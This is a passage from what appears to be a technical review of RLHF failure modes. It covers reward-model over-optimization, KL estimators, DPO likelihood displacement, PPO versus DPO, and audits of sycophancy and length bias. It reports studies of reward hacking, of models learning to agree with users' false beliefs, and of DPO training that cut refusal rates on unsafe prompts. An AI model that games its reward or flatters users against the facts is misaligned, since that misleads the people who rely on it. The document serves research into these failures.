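| 0.6B, noisy, best-of-N | 95.1% | 95.4% | 77.5% | 53.7% |
| 1.7B, noisy, best-of-N | 96.3% | 95.7% | 74.3% | 51.1% |
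| 4B, exact, reweighting | 97.0% | 96.3% | 72.1% | 47.6% |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. The evidence for √log M over log M is much weaker. For the smallest proxy the two are statistically indistinguishable, and with noisy labels log M fits slightly better. For the larger proxies with exact labels, √log M has a small but statistically significant advantage. The choice makes little practical difference, because if both formulas agreed at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the log M formula would predict a rise only 14% larger than the √log M formula at 300 million.

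The fitted curves also include a constant that the theoretical bound doesn't have, so although they support the predicted shape, the measured gain need not rise by 41% between a thousand and a million comparisons. Every prompt in the training data had 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts and the largest 1,000. The benefit of more comparisons here therefore comes largely from more varied prompts.

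In the noisy runs, the judge's choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula, so the worse answer sometimes won, which reversed 33.6% of the labels. The gains still grew at roughly the predicted rate, though the fits were looser. This is consistent with the theory, because random mistakes of this kind average out over many comparisons and change only the constant factor in the predicted rate.

Label noise may make over-optimization worse when data are limited. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework that simulates human annotators with language models, reproduced the over-optimization seen with human labels only when the simulated annotators were about as inconsistent as people. But over-optimization can also occur without noise, since the gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments even though their labels contained none.

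### Is the metric wrong, or does it fail to generalize?

These experiments allow a better test of Lambert's view that over-optimization is a problem with the metric rather than with generalization. Lambert argues that the policy does get better at earning the proxy reward, but "the metric itself was never quite right".

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the labels always agreed with the gold reward, yet the gold reward still peaked and then fell. More comparisons from the same judge reduced the problem. If over-optimization had come from labels that reward the wrong thing, correct labels should have prevented it, and more labels of the same kind shouldn't have helped. In their setting, the reward model was wrong at least partly because it had failed to generalize from a limited sample.

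The view is more defensible as a claim about the policy. A policy that earns a high proxy reward on new prompts has generalized well, and the fault is in the reward model. Lambert is also right that over-optimization differs from ordinary overfitting, because a reward model can do well on held-out comparisons and still be a bad training target.

The clearest evidence that a more accurate proxy can train a worse policy comes from Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They used proxies with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to train policies to write stories, which a judge with 32 billion parameters then rated. Some proxies gave a verdict immediately, and others reasoned first. Those that reasoned agreed with the judge more often on held-out pairs of stories written by people, but in seven of eight matched settings their policies reached a lower peak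 in the judge's ratings. The two kinds of proxy were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not explain the difference. In a separate run, a proxy with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. Rafailov and colleagues similarly found almost no relation between the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward and the quality of the policy.

Over-optimization can therefore be a failure to generalize from the answers in the comparisons to the answers the tuned policy writes. Held-out comparisons of the same kind don't test for this failure.

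The effect of proxy size is harder to classify. Small proxies may be unable to express the judge's scores, which would be model misspecification. But larger pretrained models also learn more from the same number of comparisons, and Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies generally improved faster as data increased. Separating the two explanations would require giving a small proxy more data until its gold reward stopped rising. Even the smallest proxy in Aouad and colleagues' experiments was still improving at 300,000 comparisons.

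### Where a simulated judge can mislead

The judge's labels are correct by definition, so these experiments can't show how much harm biased labels do. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. Training on real preference data can involve both biased labels and estimation error, and the results give no reason to think that estimation error is the larger problem.

The judge in each of these gold-reward experiments was also larger than the proxies, by a factor ranging from 2 to more than 100. This makes the judge hard to imitate, as a person would be, but human preferences may be harder for a reward model to learn than another language model's, because a person isn't a larger version of the same network. However, proxies with a few million parameters probably make over-optimization look worse than it would be with the much larger reward models that developers can use.

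The judge is also a learned model, and its scores may be unreliable for the same unfamiliar answers that mislead the proxy. Raychev and colleagues trained their judge on votes for Reddit stories, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. When they used a different large model to compare stories from the two kinds of policy, it agreed with their judge's ranking of the policies in only 42 of 80 cases, close to chance.

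A policy can also earn a high gold reward even when its outputs have lost variety. In one of their settings, 94% of the stories from the higher-rated policy began with the same line.

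## Experiments that keep the reward and change the training

Two training runs that use the same reward model, prompts and β share an exact optimum, π_fit, so their misspecification and estimation errors are equal. Any difference in V between the two trained policies is therefore a difference in optimization error.

A policy's shortfall from π_fit can be measured with either the fitted reward or the true reward. On the training objective, which uses the fitted reward, the shortfall is β × KL(π_trained, π_fit), which is never negative. The optimization term in the three-way split uses the true reward, so it can have either sign. In the earlier worked example, stopping early lost 0.020 on the training objective but raised the true value by 0.126. Experiments are therefore easiest to interpret when researchers know the true reward.

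### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

PPO and similar methods learn from differences between the scores of sampled answers, so the policy hardly changes if all the scores are nearly the same. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this effect through reward variance, the variance of the scores across answers sampled from the policy. Accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks answers, so an accurate reward model can still have low reward variance.

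Suppose a policy gives two answers equally often, and the reward model scores the better one higher by Δ. With exact gradients, tiny steps and no KL penalty, the time needed to raise the better answer's probability to 90% is proportional to 1/Δ. A gap of 0.1 therefore takes ten times as long as a gap of 1, even though both reward models rank the answers correctly. Multiplying every score by ten would remove this delay, but it wouldn't help much if most of the reward model's range came from differences between answers that the policy almost never gives.

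Razin and colleagues prove that as the reward variance shrinks, the time needed for a fixed improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3. They also prove, for policies that can set each answer's probability separately, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The best reward model also depends on the starting policy, because the variance depends on the answers the policy usually gives.

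Their main experiment trained Pythia-2.8B on UltraFeedback prompts, with another reward model, ArmoRM, supplying the gold reward. The training method was RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO. They compared seven rewards on a common scale, five of which are in this table:

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the starting policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
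| Proxy trained on the starting policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy trained on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward with smaller gaps, same ranking | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The reward in the last row improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on one proxy raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. Across the six rewards other than the gold reward, the gain in gold reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies, and could fall.

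The run that trained on the gold reward is the clearest case of optimization error, because its reward was correct by definition. The reward with smaller gaps is harder to classify. It ranks responses correctly, but its score differences are too small, so with any KL penalty its exact optimum is also too close to the reference policy, which is misspecification. The comparison also leaves out KL divergence. Accurate rewards typically reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence, so they would look better on V.

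Best-of-N doesn't have this problem, since it only needs the reward model to rank responses correctly. A reward model that works well with best-of-N but trains a poor policy therefore points to optimization error. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a milder version of this pattern. When they replaced a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one, the gain from best-of-16 rose from 5.8 to 10.3 points, but the average score after PPO rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. The two averages cover different sets of benchmarks, though. Best-of-16 also applied the reward model directly to the test prompts, while PPO used it on other prompts, so any improvement had to generalize to the test prompts.

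### How the KL penalty enters training

The exact KL divergence is a sum over all possible answers, so developers estimate it from answers that the policy has just written. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compare two common estimates. Let ρ be a token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current policy. The estimates add up, over the tokens of an answer,

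K1 = −log ρ
K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

K1 and K3 both estimate the KL penalty correctly on average, but K3 is less noisy. Developers can subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the training loss. When the policy changes, the average penalty changes for two reasons: each answer gets a different estimate, and the policy produces answers in different proportions. Putting the estimate in the reward accounts only for the change in proportions, while putting it in the loss accounts only for the change in estimates. Of the four combinations, only K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient, because the part it omits averages to zero.

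An example with two answers, A and B, shows how large the difference can be. The reference policy gives each answer half the time, and the current policy gives A 90% of the time. The table shows how fast the penalty appears to grow as A's log-odds rise. A positive number means that the penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference policy. The last column gives the results of Shah and colleagues' training runs.

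| Estimate and position | Apparent slope | Training runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| K1 in the reward (exact) | 0.198 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Sometimes unstable |
| K3 in the loss | 0.400 | Stable |
| K3 in the reward | −0.202 | Partial or complete collapse |

Putting K3 in the reward pushes the policy in the wrong direction. The policy already gives B too rarely, and the K3 penalty is 2.39 for B but only 0.14 for A, so training makes B even rarer.

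The training runs used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. A program checked the answers, so there were no human comparisons that could be biased or too few. With β = 0.05, K1 in the reward did better than K3 in the loss, which is a popular choice with GRPO, another method related to PPO. The average relative improvement was 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on science tests for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama.

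Whether this gap is optimization error depends on which objective the developer chose, as with clipping. Using K3 in the loss in effect penalizes a different divergence, one that averages over the reference policy's tokens instead of the current policy's. If the developer wanted the standard KL penalty, the whole effect is optimization error. K1 and K3 may also apply penalties of different strength at the same β. In the two-answer example, K3 pulls the policy toward the reference twice as strongly, and in the experiments a smaller β gave better results with both methods. Part of K1's advantage could therefore come from a weaker penalty. Comparing the methods at equal KL divergence would show whether it does.

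### When preferred answers become less likely

DPO's loss depends on the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's, so it can fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability shrinks by a larger factor. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement and shows that it can happen with a single prompt and one-word answers.

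In one test, Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", and the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03. This was harmless, because variants such as "yes" took its place. But when OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply.

The explanation lies in how a language model represents words. Its last layer scores each word by multiplying the word's vector by an internal state. Suppose, for simplicity, that each vector is a single number measuring how affirmative the word is: 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". To favour "No" over "Never", training can increase the internal state, because "No" is the less negative of the two. But this helps "Yes" even more. Increasing the state by 2 has these effects:

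| Word | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No (preferred) | 85% | 13% |
| Never (rejected) | 5% | 0.1% |
| Yes (not in the data) | 10% | 86% |

"No" was 17 times as likely as "Never" and is now 126 times as likely, so the DPO loss has improved.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score for each pair. They sum the model's internal states over the tokens of the preferred answer to get a vector H₊, do the same for the rejected answer to get H₋, and calculate H₊ · H₋ − |H₊|². When they ran DPO on groups of 512 UltraFeedback comparisons, groups with higher scores had more displacement, and in the lowest-scoring groups the preferred answers became more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that displacement also occurs on test data.

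Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct to generate two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts, and labelled refusals as better than compliance. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, which were ranked with a reward model. DPO on these comparisons reduced the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. For Gemma-2B-IT, the rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

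Keeping only the 5% of comparisons with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores prevented the drop, so too few comparisons can't be the whole explanation. Training on the full dataset with an extra loss term that rewards the model for making preferred answers likely also prevented it, although filtering raised refusal rates more. The result with the extra term fits this section's criterion for optimization error, since the comparisons stayed the same.

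But poor coverage also contributes. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that DPO has no preference signal for an answer that never appears in the data. Many policies can therefore fit the comparisons equally well, as in Rafailov and colleagues' explanation of over-optimization in DPO, so π_fit isn't unique. In the "No" and "Never" example, training happens to reach a bad one. The resulting loss can count as estimation error or optimization error, depending on which of these policies one takes as π_fit.

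### PPO and DPO on the same comparisons

*Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that the evaluations in the original DPO paper favoured DPO over PPO. Later studies reversed that result. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reports that PPO can outperform DPO with carefully tuned settings.

Ivison and colleagues compared PPO with DPO in one of the most careful of these experiments. They started from Tülu 2 13B, used five preference datasets with at most 60,908 comparisons each, and tested the results on 11 benchmarks. PPO's average score was higher on all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points, with a mean gain of 0.7. PPO was better at coding (+2.9), safety (+2.3) and reasoning (+1.3), but worse at truthfulness (−2.5). The choice of data mattered more than the choice of method, since DPO's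 average ranged from 54.7 to 61.0 across the datasets.

A more recent comparison shows that the ranking can depend on the starting model. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compares DPO with training directly on a reward, using Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers. The table gives each trained model's win rate against the original instruction-tuned model of its family, excluding ties. "Fine-tuned" means the model first learned to imitate example answers.

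| Starting model | Method | Qwen | Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | DPO | 46.9% | 47.1% |
| Original | Direct reward | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| Fine-tuned | DPO | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| Fine-tuned | Direct reward | 73.8% | 75.9% |

For Qwen, fine-tuning reverses the order. Fine-tuning alone already reached a win rate of 79.0%, so DPO added only 3 points, while direct-reward training ended up lower. According to the paper, these win rates are against a shared opponent and don't rank the methods head to head.

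Even with identical comparisons, a gap between PPO and DPO isn't purely optimization error, because the two methods generally have different exact optima. The gap in V is

V(PPO) − V(DPO) = [V(π_fit for RLHF) − V(π_fit for DPO)] + [optimization error of DPO − optimization error of PPO]

The first bracket is zero only if the fitted reward and DPO's implicit reward lead to the same policy. The proofs about unlimited data showed that the two policies can differ when the reward or policy class is too small, and limited data can also make them differ. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, PPO also used new answers that the policy wrote during training and the reward model scored, while DPO saw only the answers in the dataset. The KL penalty works differently too. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that DPO enforces it only at the optimum, so it isn't guaranteed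 to hold in a run that stops elsewhere.

Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) propose a new way of training on a reward model's scores in *DDO-RM*. They recommend comparing training methods with the same reward model, the same prompts and an equal number of generated answers, but say that their own comparison with DPO doesn't meet this standard. *Learning to Configure Agentic AI Systems* (2026) comes closer to it in a comparison of PPO with GRPO. Both methods trained a policy to choose settings for AI agents, with success on the task as the reward. On grade-school mathematics problems, PPO's agents reached 85.7% accuracy and GRPO's reached 81.2%. DPO reached 79.8% with pairs labelled by the same reward, but needed three times as many interactions to collect them. This policy doesn't write answers to users, so the size of the gap may not carry over to preference tuning.

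### Comparing a trained policy with the exact optimum

A more direct test uses one reward model and compares the trained policy with that model's own exact optimum. Nobody can compute π_fit for a language model, but answers from the reference policy can approximate it. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, describe the necessary calculations. For one prompt, the test works as follows:

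1. Draw many answers from the reference policy and give each a weight of exp(r/β), where r is its score from the reward model.
2. Average the weights. This estimates Z, the number that makes the exact optimum's probabilities add up to one.
3. Draw answers from the trained policy and average r − β log(π_trained/π_ref). Call the result J.
4. Calculate β log Z − J.

The last figure estimates the shortfall on the training objective, which equals β × KL(π_trained, π_fit). *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same relation. In the worked example with three answers, β log Z is 1.582 and J is 1.562, so the shortfall is 0.020.

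This part of the test needs no human judgements, but finding out whether the shortfall helped or hurt also requires a gold reward for the sampled answers. The weighted average gold reward of the reference policy's answers estimates what π_fit would achieve. Researchers can then subtract each policy's KL penalty and compare π_fit with the trained policy to get the optimization term, including its sign.

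The approximation fails if the exact optimum favours answers that the reference policy rarely gives. Suppose all common answers have a score of 0, one answer in 100,000 has a score of 2, and β = 0.1. The exact optimum gives the rare answer more than 99.9% of the time, but a sample of 1,000 answers from the reference policy has a 99% chance of missing it. The estimate of β log Z would then be 0 instead of 0.849. If training had found the rare answer and always gave it, J would be 0.849 and the estimated shortfall would be −0.849. A true shortfall can't be negative, so a clearly negative estimate is a warning that the sample is too small. If training had also missed the rare answer, the estimate would give no such warning.

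As a rough rule, the test requires at least e^K samples per prompt, where K is the KL divergence of the exact optimum from the reference policy. A divergence of 9 requires about 8,000 samples, and one of 20 requires nearly 500 million. The test is therefore least reliable under strong optimization, where reward hacking is most likely.

Better sampling can extend its range. Zhao and colleagues train a model to predict which unfinished answers will score well, and copy the promising ones before completing them. They also derive lower and upper bounds on log Z, and the gap between them shows how precise the estimate is. But the upper bound requires an exact sample from the optimum, which is usually unavailable for a learned reward.

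Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, instead revise one answer repeatedly. Their method, QAlign, picks a random position in the answer, has the reference policy rewrite everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version with a probability that depends on the change in reward. If it runs long enough, it samples answers with the exact optimum's probabilities. They compared it with simple reweighting and with DPO, starting all three from the same fine-tuned Tülu 3 8B model. The reward model and the DPO model were trained on the same preference data. Each method generated 1,024 answers per question and chose a final answer by a form of voting among them.

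| Method | Average over five benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
| Starting model, plain voting | 62.3 |
| Starting model, votes reweighted by exp(r/β) | 59.2 |
| QAlign | 67.1 |
| DPO model, plain voting | 65.6 |

QAlign's 1.5-point lead over DPO could mean that DPO training fell short of its optimum. It could also come from the separate reward model, or from the value of β, which Faria and Smith chose so that QAlign would accept about half of its proposed changes. Reweighting and QAlign approximate the same optimum, yet their averages differ by 7.9 points, mostly because of one instruction-following benchmark where reweighting scored 49.5 and QAlign 75.4. At least one of them was therefore far from the optimum on that benchmark, and the approximation error may be larger than QAlign's 1.5-point lead over DPO.

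## Audits of human labels and reward models: sycophancy and length

A tuned model that flatters its users may have learned this from a reward that already favoured agreement. Researchers can look for this bias in the judges' choices and in the reward model's scores. Only the judges' choices isolate label misspecification, because the scores also contain errors from limited data and from the reward model's own limits.

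### How often judges choose agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined 15,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public dataset of human judgements. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's views. A logistic regression on these features predicted 71.3% of held-out human choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Other things being equal, judges were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs, and this was consistently among the strongest predictors. The effect was still modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Judges also favoured truthful answers.

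In a second experiment, for each of 266 misconceptions, the researchers generated 4,096 answers that agreed with the user and kept the one that an Anthropic reward model scored highest. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored these agreeing answers above a short correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than agreement, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45% of the time. The 95% figure is hard to interpret because the short corrections gave no explanation, so the agreeing answers may have scored higher more for their detail than for their agreement.

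Crowdworkers also usually chose the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging answers to other people's mistaken beliefs and couldn't look anything up, so when they chose wrongly, they had probably been persuaded rather than flattered. More judgements from people in the same position would repeat such mistakes, so this is label misspecification. Where people do prefer the truth, as Sharma and colleagues point out, more human feedback could improve the reward model.

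However, agreement is often the right response, so a dataset in which most users are right will reward it for good reason. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) took this into account in *From Preference Data to Personalization* when they audited three datasets of human comparisons. A language model graded whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer endorsed it. On 299 test items, its judgments of inappropriate agreement matched the majority of three human graders 92% of the time. The last three columns of the table show, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

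| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| hh-rlhf | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In hh-rlhf, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues used, the preference for agreement is much weaker for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own prompts, it is stronger for the invalid moral claims. In Community Alignment, judges from five countries slightly preferred the less agreeable answer when a moral claim was invalid. Human labels are therefore biased towards unwarranted agreement in some datasets, but not in all of them.

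Bhattacharjee and colleagues also suggest how correct labels could lead to sycophancy. A reward model trained on many valid claims may learn to reward agreement in general, even when the claim is false. The error would then lie in how the reward model generalizes, and comparisons involving more false claims could correct it.

The researchers didn't train a model on any of the labels they audited. In a separate experiment, they trained Llama 3.2 3B using GRPO with a language model as the judge, and changed only the judge's grading instructions between runs. For each of 20 values, they told the judge to reward the value in one run and its opposite in another. They chose values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony were to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

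After 1,000 training steps, the models agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when the judge rewarded a value and 36.9% when it rewarded its opposite. The difference had the same sign for all 20 values, and it grew from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 3.0 points at the end. The judge scored every training answer directly, so the difference could not have come from fitting a reward model to a finite sample. The result is unusually clean evidence that misspecified judgements can cause sycophancy, but the effect was small even though the researchers had selected the values to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions.

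### From a score gap to a more agreeable policy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how much a biased reward changes behaviour. Consider a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let g(y) be 1 if answer y agrees with the belief and 0 if it corrects it. By the exact solution from the first section, the share of agreeing answers after tuning is the reference policy's average of g × exp(r/β), divided by Z. Since Z is the reference policy's average of exp(r/β), subtracting the original share leaves

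change in agreement = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

where the covariance is over answers from the reference policy. Agreement increases exactly when agreeing answers tend to have larger values of exp(r/β). The formula holds for any behaviour that g can measure.

If p is the original share of agreeing answers, the formula becomes

change in agreement = p(1 − p) × (m_agree − m_correct) / Z

where m_agree and m_correct are the averages of exp(r/β) within the two groups.

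Suppose the reference policy agrees 30% of the time, agreeing answers score 1, and correcting answers score 0.5. With β = 1, the averages of exp(score/β) are 2.72 for agreeing answers and 1.65 for correcting ones. Weighting them by the original shares gives 0.82 and 1.15, so the exact optimum is to agree 0.82/1.97 = 41% of the time. With β = 0.25, the same scores raise agreement to 76%. If the reference policy agreed only 1% of the time, agreement would rise to 1.6% with β = 1 and 7% with β = 0.25. A model that starts out confident in the facts is therefore much less affected.

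When optimization is weak, a simpler approximation works:

change in agreement ≈ p(1 − p) × (average score of agreeing answers − average score of correcting answers) / β

For the example this gives increases of 10.5 and 42 points, while the exact increases are 11.4 and 46.

The formula also helps explain a mixed result from Sharma and colleagues. Choosing the best of up to 32 answers with the Claude 2 reward model made a model less likely to repeat a user's false attribution of a poem, but this error became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. The reward model was the same, but the starting policies and training prompts were different, which also affects the covariance. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training stages had probably contributed.

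### From judges' choices to a score gap

To connect the gap to the labels, Shapira and colleagues define a bias statistic. They take every pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, weighted by how often the reference policy gives them, and average the log-odds that judges choose the agreeing one:

B = average of log(P / (1 − P)), where P is the chance that the agreeing answer wins

B equals the difference between the two groups' average scores if judges follow the Bradley-Terry formula, comparisons are unlimited, and the reward model can take any form. In the example, the gap of 0.5 means that judges choose agreement in 62% of comparisons. This mild preference in the labels is enough to produce a model that agrees with a false belief 76% of the time.

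A high win rate doesn't guarantee a positive B. Suppose that 90% of the agreeing answers beat a correction 70% of the time, while the other 10% win only once in 10,000 comparisons. Agreeing answers then win 63% of comparisons overall, but B is −0.16 because that 10% has extremely low scores. Weak optimization would therefore make this policy agree less often.

The result also weakens when no set of scores can reproduce the judges' choices. If all win probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, the score gap is at least B − ε/0.09, where ε is the reward model's average error in those probabilities. With B = 0.5, an average error of 2 percentage points guarantees a gap of at least 0.28, but above 4.5 points the bound no longer guarantees a positive gap. The paper constructs a case in which B is positive and the fitted gap is negative.

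Judges may favour agreement with a falsehood because they find it kinder or because they hold the same false belief. If they share the belief, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but don't test it. The large gap for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena fits the conjecture, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the answers.

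### Scoring 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers

Shapira and colleagues based their audit on factual questions to which a user had added a wrong suggestion or a challenge. One user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they instructed a language model to support the user in 64 answers and to put accuracy first in another 64. They then scored all 128 answers with public reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons.

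Corrections had the higher average score on most prompts, but agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30–40% of them, and there the scores would push a policy towards the user's mistake. That share was similar across question sets and reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer by asking "Are you sure?"

The researchers then tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. They divided the prompts by which group had scored higher, using answers from one model, and applied best-of-N to another model's answers. As N grew, agreement increased on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the others. Their formula for best-of-N leads one to expect this:

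change in agreement = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of reference answers that score no higher than the given one. The test confirms that a reward gap carries over to new answers and affects which ones best-of-N selects. It says nothing about where the gap came from.

A model tuned with PPO was also more sycophantic than its starting point across all prompts. Since corrections scored higher on most prompts, the average score gaps alone don't explain this increase. The increase could come from larger changes on the minority of prompts where agreement scored higher, or from something else about that training run.

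Shapira and colleagues' instruction to support the user may also have led to warmer or more confident text, and a reward model may favour that style whatever the answer claims. They acknowledge this but didn't control for length or tone. Having a model write agreeing and correcting answers in the same style and at the same length would show how much of the gap remains.

### Biased labels or poor estimates?

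Shapira and colleagues' theory assumes unlimited comparisons, but the reward models they audited were trained on finite datasets. Even unbiased labels could have produced their main result. Suppose judges favour corrections over agreement by 0.5 on every prompt, and limited data add a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1.3 to each prompt's estimated gap. The reward model will then score agreement higher on 35% of prompts.

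The audit provides weak evidence against the explanation that small reward models favour agreement because they can't represent the judges' preferences. If that were the cause, larger models would probably favour agreement less often, but the share of prompts on which models favoured it was similar at every size. However, the models also differed in architecture and training data, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

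Random errors in the scores can also make a policy more sycophantic, even when agreeing answers score no higher on average. In the table, the reference policy again agrees 30% of the time. The second column repeats the earlier example, in which all agreeing answers score 0.5 higher. In the third column, agreeing and other answers have the same average score, but the agreeing answers' scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, perhaps because judges rarely compared such answers.

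| β | Agreement with a constant gap of 0.5 | Agreement with random errors only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 41% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 76% | 76% |
| 0.2 | 84% | 91% |

Random errors raise agreement because the exponential gives more weight to an overestimate than to an equally large underestimate. An audit of average scores would find no problem in the third column. The policies' agreement rates would be the same at β = 0.25, although one problem comes from the labels and the other from too little data.

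Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that prevents tuning from increasing agreement with false beliefs. They choose the policy with the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary RLHF optimum, on the condition that it agrees no more often than the reference policy. They prove that this is the same as subtracting a penalty from the score of each agreeing answer:

penalty = max(0, β × log(m_agree / m_correct))

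In the example with the constant gap, a penalty of 0.5 at every β cancels the gap and returns agreement to 30%. With random errors only, the penalty is 0.125 at β = 1 and 0.5 at β = 0.25, and agreement again returns to 30%. A developer therefore could not tell from the correction's success which error had caused the sycophancy.

The penalty also reduces agreement only to the reference policy's level, even when the ideal level is lower. If responses that correct the user are truly better by 0.5, the ideal policy in this example would agree 21% of the time at β = 1 and 5% at β = 0.25. The penalty also requires a detector that recognizes agreement with a false belief, and a policy trained against the detector may exploit its mistakes. Shapira and colleagues didn't test the penalty in training, though they cite an earlier experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy under best-of-N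 sampling by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward.

To identify the cause, researchers could ask people to compare the audit's agreeing and correcting answers. If people favoured the corrections on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, the problem would be the reward model's training data or capacity. If they favoured agreement, the labels would be biased. The test would need about 130 comparisons per prompt to distinguish a 62% preference from an even split. More comparisons of the same kind would then help to distinguish limited data from limited capacity.

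The crowdworker experiment by Sharma and colleagues comes closest to the first test, but it used only five people per pair. Sharma and colleagues also compared the Claude 2 reward model with an ideal judge that always prefers the truth, using each to select among 4,096 answers from a model instructed to agree with the user. For the hardest misconceptions, the selected answer was sycophantic about 75% of the time with the Claude 2 reward model and 25% with the ideal judge. The 50-point difference measures the harm from the reward model's errors, but it combines misspecification and estimation error.

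### Length: a small bias in the labels and a large one in the reward

Tuned models also tend to write longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied this tendency in the labels, in the reward model and during PPO. They trained Llama-7B models on three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of answers to general questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains artificial comparisons between an answer prompted to be better and one prompted to be worse.

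| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average length before PPO, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Comparisons in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Same correlation, with length-balanced data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
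| Same correlation, with added mismatched answers | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

Comparing answers of similar length from before and after PPO shows how much of the reward gain was due to length. For WebGPT, almost all of the gain disappeared in this comparison.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a chosen length. Simulated judges preferred the resulting models to the starting models 56%, 59% and 64% of the time on the three datasets, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for ordinary PPO. But the simulated judges may themselves favour longer answers. Training for length also changed more than the length of the answers. On WebGPT, the trained model's answers averaged 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens but a win rate of only 48%.

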